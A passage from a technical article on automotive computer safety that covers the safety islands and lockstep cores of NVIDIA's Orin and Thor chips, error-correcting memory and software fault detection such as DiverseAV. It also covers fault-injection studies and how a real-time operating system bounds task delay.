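| Memory in the developer kit | 32 GB, up to 200 GB/s | 64 GB, 273 GB/s |
| Separate safety microcontroller | Infineon Aurix TC397 | Renesas U2A16 |
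| Power of the developer kit | 200 W | 350 W |

The application cores run the operating system and ordinary programs such as a conventional planner. The graphics processor and the neural-network accelerators do the repetitive arithmetic of perception, and the optical-flow unit estimates how each part of an image has moved since the previous image. They all share the same main memory. Thor has about four times Orin's computing power but only a third more memory bandwidth, so its units are more likely to wait for data.

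NVIDIA rates the in-vehicle version of its Thor kit for 0 to 45 °C, and the bench version only up to 35 °C. Neither is a production computer. Other suppliers build the boards for cars on sale, and those boards must withstand winter nights and the heat of a parked car in summer.

### The safety island

Orin also contains a safety island, a small, separate computer that supervises the rest of the chip. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes four pairs of Cortex-R52 cores, each with 512 KB of directly attached memory, and they share another 3 MB. The island has its own clock crystal and voltage rail, and hardware firewalls stop the rest of the chip from disturbing it. It runs roughly 10 billion instructions a second, which is fast enough for vehicle control but much too slow for large neural networks.

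NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* describes how the chip reports a fault. A detector on the chip signals the island's safety manager, which interrupts an R52 core. Software on that core then alerts the microcontroller outside the chip through a data link and a dedicated error pin. The queue for errors from two kinds of flash storage holds only one entry, so a critical error can be lost while the system is reporting a minor one. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from that storage as the most severe kind.

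The island is also less independent than its name implies. It has no permanent storage, so the main chip's start-up program has to load the island's software each time. It also shares a piece of silicon with the main chip, so overheating or a crack could damage both.

### Lockstep and staggered execution

In lockstep, two cores run the same instructions and a comparator checks their outputs continuously. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the outputs differ as soon as the bad value reaches them. The comparator cannot identify the faulty core, so the system usually stops or restarts.

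A dip in the supply voltage is harder to detect because it affects both cores at once. If both are executing the same instruction at that moment, they may make the same mistake, and the comparator will miss it because their outputs match. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly independent parts.

Designers therefore stagger the cores. In the Hercules chips, the second core receives its inputs two clock cycles late, and a delay circuit holds back the first core's outputs by the same two cycles so that the comparator still receives matching pairs. The dip then affects the cores at different points in the program and will probably cause different errors. Texas Instruments also places the cores at least 100 micrometres apart, lays out their circuits differently and gives each its own clock path and power ring.

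Lockstep does not catch programming errors or cover the memory. According to Texas Instruments, the comparator in another of its chips can test itself for latent faults using matching and mismatching inputs.

Lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one. Duplicating a small R52 adds little chip area or power, but duplicating a graphics processor adds a lot, because it fills much of the chip and draws most of the power. Alcaide and colleagues therefore proposed running each calculation twice on different parts of a single graphics processor and comparing the results on a lockstep microcontroller.

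### Error-correcting memory

Duplicating all of the memory would be wasteful, so an error-correcting code protects it instead by adding a few check bits to each block of data. The memory controller calculates these bits at every write and checks them at every read. The common type of code corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two.

Larger errors can fool it. Suppose a code adds e check bits to d data bits. Among the 2^(d+e) patterns that the memory could return, 2^d are valid. The code also accepts every pattern that is one bit away from a valid one, because it assumes a single-bit error and "repairs" it. If a fault scrambles many bits at random, the chance that the error goes undetected is therefore

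(d + e + 1) / 2^e

*Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* (Buch, 2023) derives this result and checks it by simulation. With 64 data bits and 8 check bits, a common arrangement, 28.5% of such errors escape. With 256 data bits and 16 check bits, only 0.4% do, even though the check bits take up proportionally less memory.

For one recent automotive memory chip, Buch attributes about 30% of the failure rate to multi-bit and addressing errors. If 28.5% of those go undetected, about 8.6% of all the chip's failures do. The memory alone would then score 91.4% on the single-point fault metric, enough for ASIL B but well short of the 97% required for ASIL C. Buch also cites a server study that found an even split between single-bit and multi-bit faults, which would lower the score to about 86%. Buch works for Micron, which sells memory, but a team from Kaiserslautern, Fraunhofer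 and Mercedes-Benz used a different method and also found common error-correcting codes inadequate.

Even 91.4% is too high, because a fault in the address lines can return a valid block from the wrong place, and a code that covers only the data will not detect the error. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* describes a version for its automotive platform that also detects address errors. It is on by default in safety builds of the software and off in development builds, so a developer may be testing a less protected machine than the one in the finished car.

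An earlier NVIDIA driving platform used 10 check bits for every 256 data bits, according to NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*. Buch's formula gives an undetected share of 26% for that design. NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, which covers an industrial version of Thor, lists 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, the same ratio as Buch's stronger code. If Thor's code uses the extra bits as well as Buch's does, its undetected share is 0.4%.

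Thor's hardware corrects single-bit errors, and the safety island logs them. The island also scans the memory in the background, correcting single errors before they can become double errors. After a double error, the island resets the chip, and the start-up software stops using the damaged area. The reset prevents the software from using corrupt data but leaves a moving car without its main computer.

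Error correction can take up memory and bandwidth, so some designers protect only part of the data. Texas Instruments' *Enabling TI's inline ECC for DDR* recommends protecting programs and critical data but not camera images. A flipped bit can crash a program, but in an image it usually changes one pixel until the next image arrives.

### Self-tests, voltage monitors and clocks

Some faults do no harm until the chip uses the broken part, and a self-test can find them before then. NVIDIA's *IST* describes the test that runs when the driver switches the car on. The external microcontroller requests the test, and a controller inside the SoC takes over the whole chip. The controller feeds stored patterns through the logic and memory, compares the results with the correct ones, and saves the outcome. After a restart, software sends the results to the microcontroller, which determines what happens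 next. The test helps NVIDIA reach the coverage of more than 90% it needs for ASIL B. For Orin, the patterns take up 1.3 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Partition Requirements*.

A test that takes over the whole chip cannot run while the car is driving. It finds permanent damage but not a bit that flips during a drive, and a robotaxi that stays switched on all day is tested only once a day. Because start-up time is also limited, the start-up logic test on Infineon's Aurix TC4x microcontrollers covers only the safety-related logic, about 8 to 10% of the storage elements. A fuller test can run when the driver switches the car off.

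Voltage and clock monitors detect faults that could affect every circuit at once. If the supply voltage leaves its permitted range, a voltage monitor can hold the chip in reset before the logic starts to miscalculate. A clock monitor compares the tick counts of two clocks and reports a mismatch. Without it, a clock running 10% slow would make every 100 ms timer take 111 ms, and the software could not detect the error.

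A watchdog timer detects programs that hang. The software has to reset the timer regularly, or the watchdog restarts the chip. A simple watchdog misses a program stuck in a loop that keeps resetting the timer, so stricter versions also reject resets that come too early or require the correct answer to a question. Texas Instruments recommends a watchdog outside the chip because an internal one could fail together with the program it monitors.

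### Why a fast chip has a slow partner

According to NVIDIA's June 2026 safety brief for industrial machines, Thor's development process complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but even with all these protections, the chip meets only ASIL B for random hardware failures. This distinction can be unclear in publicity. For example, NVIDIA's announcement of the Thor developer kit describes the platform as "developed for ISO 26262 ASIL-D functional safety" and does not mention ASIL B in that passage.

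Orin has the same split rating, which NVIDIA attributes to assessments by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. Its board and the complete system also passed an ASIL D assessment, but only at the concept stage. According to Texas Instruments' *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022), the Jacinto 7 family reaches ASIL D for random faults only in its built-in microcontroller section, and up to ASIL B elsewhere. A large chip has more circuits that can fail, and duplicating them all would be very expensive.

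Carmakers therefore usually add a separate ASIL D microcontroller. It has far less computing power than the SoC, but it can run a small program every millisecond with very predictable timing. This makes it more useful than a fast SoC for handling a steering fault that becomes dangerous in 10 ms, because the perception software on the SoC produces a new list of objects only every 100 ms.

In a typical design, the microcontroller starts the SoC, monitors it for regular signals that it is still running, and checks that its commands are within limits before passing them to the steering and brakes. If the SoC reports an error or stops sending these signals, the microcontroller can block its commands and restart it. In the industrial Orin computer described in NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, the microcontroller is always on, monitors temperatures, voltages and currents, and directly controls the SoC's power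 pins.

The island and the microcontroller have overlapping roles, but each has distinct abilities. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) explains that a supervisor closely connected to the fast chip can monitor more of its internal activity and react sooner, while a more loosely connected one is easier to reuse with other chips. A supervisor on separate silicon can also survive a failure of the fast chip. According to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*, the company redesigned its microcontroller software for Thor to work with several vendors' parts. This makes a carmaker less dependent on one supplier over the life of the car.

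This arrangement is not enough for a driverless car at speed, which cannot simply switch off. Alcaide and colleagues point out that the microcontroller can detect that the graphics processor has failed but cannot detect pedestrians in its place, and they conclude that the graphics processor must reach ASIL D on its own. That holds only if nothing else can stop the car. A microcontroller could follow a stopping path that the planner prepared earlier, as in Sagmeister and colleagues' race car, but it could not detect obstacles along the way. The other option is a second fast computer.

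### Tesla, Mobileye and the research PC

| Computer | Main driving chips | Published ASIL for random faults |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Orin or Thor | one, or several on a larger board | B |
| Tesla AI4 | two identical Tesla chips | none |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High | one to four, depending on the product | B(D) for the earlier EyeQ5 |
| Apollo or Autoware PC | Intel processor and NVIDIA graphics card | none |

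Tesla put the second fast computer on the same board. In the 2019 version, each of the two chips had its own memory and ran its own copy of the software, and the chips compared their plans before the car acted. Each chip also had a lockstep pair of cores to check the final commands. AI4, introduced in 2023, kept the two-chip layout. In late 2025, Elon Musk said that its successor, AI5, would not be available in volume until mid-2027. The layout helps if one chip breaks, but not if there is an error in the software they share. The second chip can also provide extra computing power, and a hacker known as Green, who examines Tesla's software, reported that the 2019 computer had begun to spread its work over both chips. If so, neither chip could have taken over all the work if the other failed.

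Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, builds larger systems by adding copies of its EyeQ chip. SuperVision, which requires an attentive driver, uses two EyeQ6 High chips, and the driverless system Drive uses four. The company rated the earlier EyeQ5 as ASIL B(D), so a carmaker must pair it with a second element to meet an ASIL D requirement.

A PC that runs Autoware or Baidu's Apollo, such as the industrial machine that Wang and colleagues mention, usually has no safety island or lockstep cores. Autoware's installation guide specifies eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, which many office computers have. Developers can add an external watchdog and an automotive microcontroller to check the PC's commands, and some research vehicles have them. Without them, the test driver has to watch the road to notice that the computer has frozen.

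## Random hardware faults and how software can catch them

Lockstep cores and error-correcting memory leave much of a large chip unchecked. The arithmetic units and control logic of a graphics processor usually have no second copy to check them against, so an error there can reach the steering without triggering any hardware detector. Software can look for such errors by running a calculation twice or comparing two versions of a command. How well this works depends on how often a fault changes what the car does and whether a single fault can corrupt both versions in the same way.

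### Transient and permanent faults

A transient fault disturbs a circuit once without damaging it. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) lists power-supply spikes, electrostatic discharge and radiation as causes of random faults. For example, a particle strike can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and the next write to that location removes the error. A permanent fault is a physical defect that affects every calculation using the damaged part. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such defects to wear and small variations in manufacturing.

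Some transient faults behave like permanent ones. The software keeps a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in memory and reuses them for every image. If a transient fault flips a bit in a weight, the memory hardware is undamaged, but the network processes every later image with the wrong weight until the software reloads the network.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips. A computer typically stores a distance of 25 m as a 32-bit number with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the distance by about two thousandths of a millimetre. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 25 m into 12.5 m, and flipping the exponent bit two places higher turns 25 m into 400 m. A check for impossible values might well accept 400 m, since the next car on a quiet road could be that far away.

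### Masked, crashed, hung or silently wrong

A fault in a running program can have four outcomes. It is masked if the output stays the same, perhaps because the program overwrites the damaged number before using it. It can cause a crash, for example when a corrupted address points outside the program's memory and the operating system stops the program. It can cause a hang, in which the program never finishes, for example when a flipped bit makes a loop counter enormous. It can also cause silent data corruption, in which the program produces a wrong result without any error signal.

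A watchdog detects crashes and hangs because they interrupt the program's regular signals, so the car can start its fallback. After silent data corruption, the program still sends commands on time and in the right format, so the watchdog does not trigger and the car follows the wrong command.

Silent data corruption also occurs in large computing clusters. Tung and colleagues cite figures attributing to it 1.4% of the unexpected graphics-processor interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3 language model, which used up to 16,000 processors. A cluster can repeat a suspicious calculation later, but a car has to act on the result within a fraction of a second.

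### Measuring faults by causing them

Any one chip fails too rarely for engineers to wait for natural faults, so they use fault injection. They run a program normally, run it again with a deliberate error, and compare the results. A tool called NVBitFI injects errors on NVIDIA graphics processors by changing bits in the register that holds an instruction's result. Jha and colleagues imitate a transient fault by corrupting one execution of one instruction, and a permanent fault by corrupting every execution of one type of instruction. They cite earlier work in which silent-error rates estimated by software fault injection were comparable to those from particle-beam tests.

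A more detailed method simulates the chip's individual logic gates and holds one wire permanently at 0 or 1, but it is far too slow for a driving program. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator-hours to test 63 very small programs on a model of an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor. About 25,000 of their simulations ended in silent data corruption and about 28,000 in a hang or a detected error, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect produced no warning.

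The corrupted values also differed from what simpler experiments assume. About 51% had become zero. Of the rest, excluding a few special values, fewer than 40% had exactly one flipped bit. Some programs look for hardware errors by checking for infinities and "not a number" (the code for an undefined result), but these made up only 1% of the corrupted values. A single fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output from one section of the chip.

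An experiment that flips one bit at a time may therefore understate the damage a broken chip can do. In an object detector, a block of zeros could erase the evidence of a pedestrian and look like ordinary empty road. However, the percentages apply to permanent defects in one data-centre design, so they are weak evidence about particle strikes or the exact rates in an automotive chip.

The study also partly explains why so many faults do no harm. Bits near the low end of a number flipped more often than those near the high end. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that errors in the low-order bits of the weights barely affect the accuracy of vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network.

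### Two copies and alternate camera images

Running the driving program on two computers and comparing their commands can catch silent data corruption, but it doubles the hardware. DiverseAV, by Jha and colleagues, runs two copies of the program on one computer and sends camera images to them alternately. Each copy does about half the work, so the total computing load hardly rises.

If both copies received the same images, a permanent fault such as a broken multiplier would spoil both calculations in the same way and go undetected. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, but their bits differ considerably. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in all three colour channels, 18 of its 24 bits change. In KITTI, a set of recordings from a real car, the median pixel changed by 8 bits between images, while the centre of a typical object moved only 5 pixels. The two copies should therefore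 give similar commands on a working chip, but a defective circuit operates on different numbers in each copy and will probably make their commands differ more.

Even on a fault-free chip, the copies' commands never match exactly, so the detector needs limits for normal differences. These were set using three long simulated drives without faults. For each range of speed and acceleration, the detector stored the largest difference between the copies' throttle and brake commands. For each rate of turning, it stored the largest difference between their steering commands. In operation, it raises an alarm if the difference, averaged over a few images, exceeds the stored limit.

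Jha and colleagues tested a neural network that took images from three front cameras and predicted four points along the car's path, which a conventional controller turned into commands. They ran the program in the CARLA simulator at 40 images a second, in three dangerous situations: a car 25 m ahead brakes hard, a car cuts in from the next lane, and two vehicles collide in front. They injected faults into the processor cores and the graphics processor, but not into memory, which they assumed error-correcting codes would protect.

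| Location and type of fault | Runs with an active fault | Crash or hang | Collision | More than 2 m off course, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor, transient | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| Graphics processor, permanent | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |
| Processor cores, transient | 1,068 | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Processor cores, permanent | 1,179 | 860 | 0 | 0 |

Only 37 of the 3,039 graphics-processor faults, or 1.2%, led to a collision or a large deviation. Another 12% made the software crash or hang, and the remaining 87% had no serious effect on the drive. Permanent faults were about five times as likely as transient ones to be hazardous.

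Faults in the processor cores caused no collisions, but that result may not apply to other software. This program used the cores mainly to load and set up the network, so most faults either stopped the program or had no effect. Many driving programs run a conventional planner on those cores, where a fault can corrupt a number and produce a wrong trajectory.

### How well DiverseAV detects faults

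The detector's recall is the share of hazardous faults it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that concern a hazardous fault. Jha and colleagues compared DiverseAV with a single copy that checked its own commands for sudden jumps, and with two full copies on separate processors.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, looking for sudden jumps | 0.17 | 0.52 | none |
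| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | twice the memory |
| Two full copies | 0.18 | 0.84 | twice the processors and memory |

The single copy did poorly because normal driving also produces sudden jumps, such as when the car switches from accelerating to braking. The two full copies caught nearly as many hazards as DiverseAV, but most of their alarms concerned faults that did not endanger the car in the test. Jha and colleagues count these as false alarms because each one would take a working car out of service. That is reasonable for a transient fault, but a permanent fault may cause a hazard later, so an early alarm could be worth the interruption.

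DiverseAV raised main-memory use from 431 to 862 MB and graphics memory from 198 to 396 MB. The load on each processor rose by about one percentage point. The added memory and load are small because the network is small and used only about 14% of the graphics processor to begin with. Two copies of a model that occupies 10 GB would take up most of the 32 GB in NVIDIA's Orin developer kit.

The detection results are based on only 37 hazards, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall of 0.87 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.94. Jha and colleagues also estimate a probability of about 0.001 that a fault will both endanger the car and escape detection. That probability is low mainly because so few faults were hazardous, and DiverseAV missed about one in eight of the hazardous ones.

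There is even less evidence on false alarms. DiverseAV raised none in 150 fault-free test runs, but each run lasted at most a minute, for a total of no more than two and a half hours. That is too little time to statistically rule out a rate of one false alarm per hour, which would make a robotaxi service unworkable.

Halving the image rate for each copy may also carry a risk. Jha and colleagues point to earlier work in which a commercial driving system stayed safe in many scenarios when its camera rate fell from 30 to 10 images a second. A system that already runs near its minimum rate has less room for such a cut. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of a driving program that received 10 images a second. When 10% of the images went missing, the car completed 94% of its car-following runs but only 55% of its overtaking runs. Random losses are harder to handle than a regular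 alternation, so DiverseAV might do better, but its designers would have to test it on the more demanding manoeuvres.

The method also suits some programs better than others. In the tested network, each set of images produces one command, so deciding which copy should drive is easy. Baidu's Apollo, however, issues commands 100 times a second from sensors that run at several rates. Two copies would produce twice as many commands, and the designers would have to either average them or let one copy drive while the other only checks it.

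When two copies disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. DiverseAV therefore hands control to a backup system, which was assumed to exist but was not included in the experiment. The alarm typically came well over a second before the collision, which is enough time for a backup that is already running to take over.

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* takes a similar approach to object detection. Each copy receives the same image with a little random noise or another slight change. The program compares the detected objects instead of the exact bits, and with three copies it can take a majority vote. The paper proposes this as a defence against the network's own inaccuracies as well as hardware faults. It should help with borderline errors that such small changes can reverse, but not with mistakes the network repeats despite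 them.

### Running a calculation twice on one graphics processor

DiverseAV compares commands at the end of the program. Designers can also duplicate individual calculations, which lets them find an error before it spreads. A graphics processor receives work as kernels, small programs that may each compute, for example, one layer of a neural network. A scheduler divides each kernel into blocks and assigns each block to one of several streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are groups of arithmetic units. The GeForce GTX 1050 Ti that Alcaide and colleagues used in their 2019 experiments has six SMs.

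When a kernel is launched twice, both copies may run on the same circuits. If the first copy finishes before the second begins, all six SMs are free again, and the scheduler may assign each block to the same SM as before. A broken multiplier in the third SM would then corrupt the same numbers in both copies, and comparing the results would not reveal the fault. Alcaide and colleagues sort kernels into three groups according to whether two copies can run side by side.

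Friendly kernels leave enough room for both copies to run at once. The programmer puts each copy in its own stream, which is a queue of work for the graphics processor. According to Alcaide and colleagues, an SM on this hardware runs work from only one stream at a time, so the copies must use different SMs. Running both copies took less than twice as long as running one, except when the program had to move or compare a lot of extra data.

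Heavy kernels need more than half of the chip's resources, so the second copy has to wait for the first. Reorganising the kernel so that fewer threads run at once and each does more work leaves room for the other copy, but it can make the program much slower. In two test programs, the reorganised version took about 2.5 times as long as simply running the heavy kernel twice. One of the two, a nearest-neighbour search, had already slowed by a factor of 32.5 because the doubled data no longer fitted in the chip's cache and the results took long to compare. After reorganisation it took roughly 80 times its original run time, which is too slow for any perception program.

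Short kernels finish within a few microseconds, before the second copy has started. Alcaide and colleagues suggest running them on the lockstep microcontroller instead. The one short kernel they could test this way took seven times as long on an ordinary processor. They expect slowdowns of 10 to 100 times in general, but a job of a few microseconds would usually still finish within a millisecond.

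Running the two copies on different circuits protects against a local defect but not against a voltage dip that affects the whole chip. Staggering their start times helps protect against such a dip, as it does in lockstep cores. The graphics processor launches the kernels one after the other, so the second copy began 9 to 18 microseconds after the first. Off-the-shelf graphics processors have no mechanism to maintain this delay once both copies are running. The study assumes that the delay persists and leaves checking this to later work.

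The experiments measured timing and overlap on general computing programs, because the team had no suitable driving benchmark. They did not measure how many faults the comparison catches. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so it will miss any corruption smaller than that tolerance.

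The results of Tung and colleagues suggest another weakness. Many of their zeros appeared because a control fault stopped a calculation from writing its result, so the memory kept its initial zeros. The two copies of a kernel share one kernel scheduler. If a scheduler fault stops both copies, and both result areas started at zero, the results will match and the comparison will miss the fault. A simple precaution would be to fill the two areas with different values before each run.

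### From NVIDIA's scheduler to Intel's

Whether friendly kernels stay separate depends on how one generation of hardware assigns work. In *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (2019), Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues note that newer graphics processors may mix different kernels on one SM more freely. They propose small hardware changes that would let software control the assignment.

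The first policy runs the copies one after the other on an otherwise idle graphics processor and starts each on a different streaming multiprocessor (SM). With six SMs, the first copy might assign its blocks to SMs 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the second starts at SM 4, so every block runs on a different SM the second time. The second policy gives each copy half of the SMs. A kernel that could have filled the whole chip takes about twice as long under either policy, and the first also makes all other work wait. Carmakers cannot add these policies to an off-the-shelf chip without the manufacturer's cooperation.

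Software can do something similar on Intel's graphics processors without new hardware. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that guarantees that the two copies of each thread use physically different execution units. The method relies on special functions that identify the hardware thread on which a program is running. The program starts exactly as many software threads as the chip has hardware threads, and each thread uses its location to determine whether to take work from the first copy or the second. This keeps the copies on different units however the scheduler places the threads (Andriotis, 2023, *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy*).

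To find the source of the overhead, Andriotis and colleagues added the changes one at a time. They first ran the kernel on half of the chip's resources, letting the scheduler choose which, and then on one fixed half. Next they ran the work twice, and finally they confined each copy to its own half. They consider the overall overhead acceptable, but that will depend on the kernel, since one that normally keeps the whole chip busy would have only half of it for each copy. If a perception run went from 80 ms to 160 ms, it would miss a 100 ms deadline even if both copies were correct.

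When a comparison fails, the computer can run the kernel a third time if the fault-tolerant time interval allows it. This will usually clear a transient fault. If the fault is permanent, the copies will keep disagreeing, and the car must switch to another computer or make a controlled stop.

### How much to trust the harmless faults

Masking can contribute more to safety than the detector does. Suppose the unprotected logic of a graphics processor has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT. If 1.2% of its faults are hazardous, as in the DiverseAV tests, the hazardous failure rate is 12 FIT. A detector that catches 87% of the hazardous faults lowers this to about 1.6 FIT, within the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for an ASIL D safety goal. Here masking reduces the hazard rate about eighty times and the detector about eight times. If the hazardous share were actually 12%, about 16 FIT would remain and the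 design would miss the target.

That share came from one network in three situations. The situations were unusually dangerous, which may make the estimate too high for ordinary driving. But none included a sharp bend, junction or overtaking manoeuvre, where a fault might do more damage.

Random sampling can also miss the rare bits where a flip is dangerous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped pairs of bits in the weights of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and ran it in the CARLA driving simulator. Random pairs had almost no effect and caused no collisions, but pairs chosen for their effect on the car's path led to a collision in most runs.

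Random faults strike bits by chance rather than targeting the worst ones, so the high collision rate does not estimate the risk they pose. It does show that a random sample with no collisions is weak evidence of safety. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be more than five million dangerous pairs, yet 400 random trials would have a 96% chance of missing them all. Standard error-correcting memory would detect most double flips, so this danger mainly concerns weights in unprotected memory.

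Yuan and Kurdahi connected real driving hardware, NVIDIA Jetson Xavier and Orin boards, to a simulator and injected one, three or five bit flips into a modular driving program. Faults in control did the most harm, followed by faults in planning and then perception. A wrong steering command affects the car immediately, whereas the program can use the next image to correct a wrong object list. Control faults were especially harmful in sharp bends, and planning faults during overtaking.

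This ranking is convenient for designers because control programs, where faults do the most damage, are usually small enough to run on lockstep cores, which makes them the easiest part to protect. Perception is the hardest part to duplicate, but it tolerates faults best.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one fault in 10,000 is hazardous, engineers need about 30,000 test runs with no hazards. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their equipment, so this would take 250 days on one test bench. They use a language model to write the test scenarios, which cuts preparation from an estimated 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. The runs take as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types shrinks only from 440 hours to about 203.

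The masking result is most convincing for transient faults. Most of them disappear within one cycle, and few mattered in either the DiverseAV tests or the tests that introduced random flips in openpilot. The result is much weaker for permanent faults, because each DiverseAV test lasted a minute at most. A defect that does no harm in that minute remains in the circuit and could do harm later, when different traffic sends different numbers through it.

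## How a real-time operating system bounds delay

A self-driving car can brake late even when its computer hardware works perfectly, if the braking program has to wait for a processor core. Much of that wait depends on the operating system, which controls what runs on each core and when one program may interrupt another. A real-time operating system (RTOS) limits the delay it adds, so engineers can calculate before any road test whether each task will meet its deadline.

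### From the sensor's signal to the task

When a radar has new data, it sends the processor an interrupt. QNX's *Interrupt handling* describes what happens next in QNX, a commercial RTOS:

1. An interrupt controller receives the signal and passes it to one processor core.
2. The core leaves its current program and runs a short handler in the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The handler marks the thread that was waiting for the radar as ready to run. It also masks the interrupt, so the radar cannot interrupt again yet.
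3. The scheduler compares the priorities of the ready threads. If the radar thread has the highest, the kernel makes a context switch: it saves the contents of the core's registers for the old program and loads those of the radar thread.
4. The radar thread reads the data, unmasks the interrupt and waits for the next one.

The handler in step 2 does very little, and the slower work of reading the radar happens in an ordinary thread with its own priority. QNX says a slow interrupt thread therefore affects only its own device. But such a thread will delay any lower-priority thread on the same core, so designers still have to choose its priority carefully.

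According to QNX's *Interrupt latency*, the worst delay is the normal delay plus the longest time that the operating system or a running process disables interrupts. The supplier can keep the kernel's part short, but a carmaker's own driver can still lengthen the delay. QNX's *Handling Hardware Interrupts* warns developers that disabling interrupts for too long can make the system miss its deadlines.

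The switch itself takes little time. *Enabling Deterministic User-Level Interrupts in Real-Time Processors via Hardware Extension* (2026) reports that an interrupt on a research processor took more than 800 clock cycles to reach a user program through the kernel, and fewer than 20 with special hardware. *CVA6-RT* (2026) reports a cut from 140 cycles to 12 on another processor, mostly because the hardware saves the registers. At 1 GHz, 800 cycles last 0.8 microseconds, and a car at 30 m/s moves about 0.02 mm in that time. Long delays occur when the urgent task has to wait for other work to finish.

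### Where an ordinary kernel adds delay

Standard Linux follows roughly the same path, but other work can delay each step, with no established limit on how long. In step 2, it runs a device's whole interrupt handler with interrupts disabled, according to the Linux Foundation's *Threaded interrupt handler*, so an urgent signal may have to wait while the core deals with a network card. The kernel then runs work that earlier handlers postponed. Some callbacks it runs in interrupt context have no limit on their run time, as Siewior notes in *How realtime kernels differ*.

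Siewior's *Theory of operation* describes two problems with step 3. First, kernel code often takes a spinlock, a lock that stops other code from changing the same data. While the code holds the lock, the scheduler cannot switch that core to a more urgent task. Second, the default scheduling policy tries to share the processor fairly, so a task that has just become ready may have to wait. Once the task is running, timer ticks and signals from other cores can still interrupt it, according to *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* (2025).

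*Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues, 2026) measured the total delay on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. A drone's control task had to run every 4 ms while other programs loaded the processor and memory. Under the default scheduling policy, the task once started 9.4 ms late and missed two cycles. With the highest fixed priority, its median delay was 0.04 ms, but its longest was 1.8 ms. A real-time version of the Linux kernel reduced the longest delay to 0.22 ms. For comparison, the study cites 0.01 to 0.02 ms for a small microcontroller with an RTOS.

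Each run lasted only 40 seconds, so none of these figures is an upper bound.

### Fixed priorities and earliest deadlines

Liu and Layland analysed two ways to choose which task runs next. Both are preemptive, meaning a more urgent task immediately interrupts a less urgent one.

With fixed priorities, each task keeps the same rank. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed ranking meets all the deadlines, ranking tasks by period, with the shortest first, does too. This ranking doesn't depend on how important the tasks are. If a planner that needs 30 ms outranked a controller that must finish within 10 ms, the controller would miss its deadline whenever the planner started first.

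The second policy, now known as earliest deadline first, always runs the task whose current deadline is nearest. Let C be a task's run time and T its period. The utilisation U is the sum of C/T over all tasks, which is the share of the processor's time that they need. Earliest deadline first meets every deadline if and only if U is at most 1. With m tasks and fixed priorities, the deadlines are certain to hold if

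U ≤ m(2^(1/m) − 1)

This limit is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. A set of tasks above the limit may still meet its deadlines. If every longer period is a whole multiple of every shorter one, fixed priorities can also use the entire processor.

In one of Liu and Layland's examples, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5 time units, and the first two each run for 1 unit per period. The third can run for only 1 unit with fixed priorities, but for 2.08 under earliest deadline first, which fully uses the processor.

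Most RTOSs for vehicles nevertheless use fixed priorities, partly because they make the effects of an overload more predictable. If the planner takes too long, it delays only lower-priority tasks. Under earliest deadline first, a planner still running at its 100 ms deadline would run ahead of a control task that became ready at that moment, because the control task's deadline is later. Liu and Layland also noted that interrupt hardware uses fixed priorities.

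### Calculating the longest response

Utilisation limits give a yes or a maybe, but they do not show how long each task takes to respond. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, calculate the longest response time R of a task from

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tj⌉ · Cj

C is the task's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take when nothing interrupts it. B is the longest time a lower-priority task can delay it by holding a lock it needs. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, where Cj is that task's worst-case execution time and Tj is the shortest time between its releases. The brackets round up to a whole number because each release may take the task's full execution time.

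The worst case occurs when all the tasks become ready to run at the same time. R appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers put R = C into the right-hand side, calculate a new R, and repeat with each new value until R stops changing.

Suppose that one core runs three tasks, each of which must finish before it next comes due, and that they share no locks:

| Task | C | T | Successive values of R | Longest response |
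|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 ms | 10 ms | 2 | 2 ms |
| Localisation | 6 ms | 20 ms | 6, 8, 8 | 8 ms |
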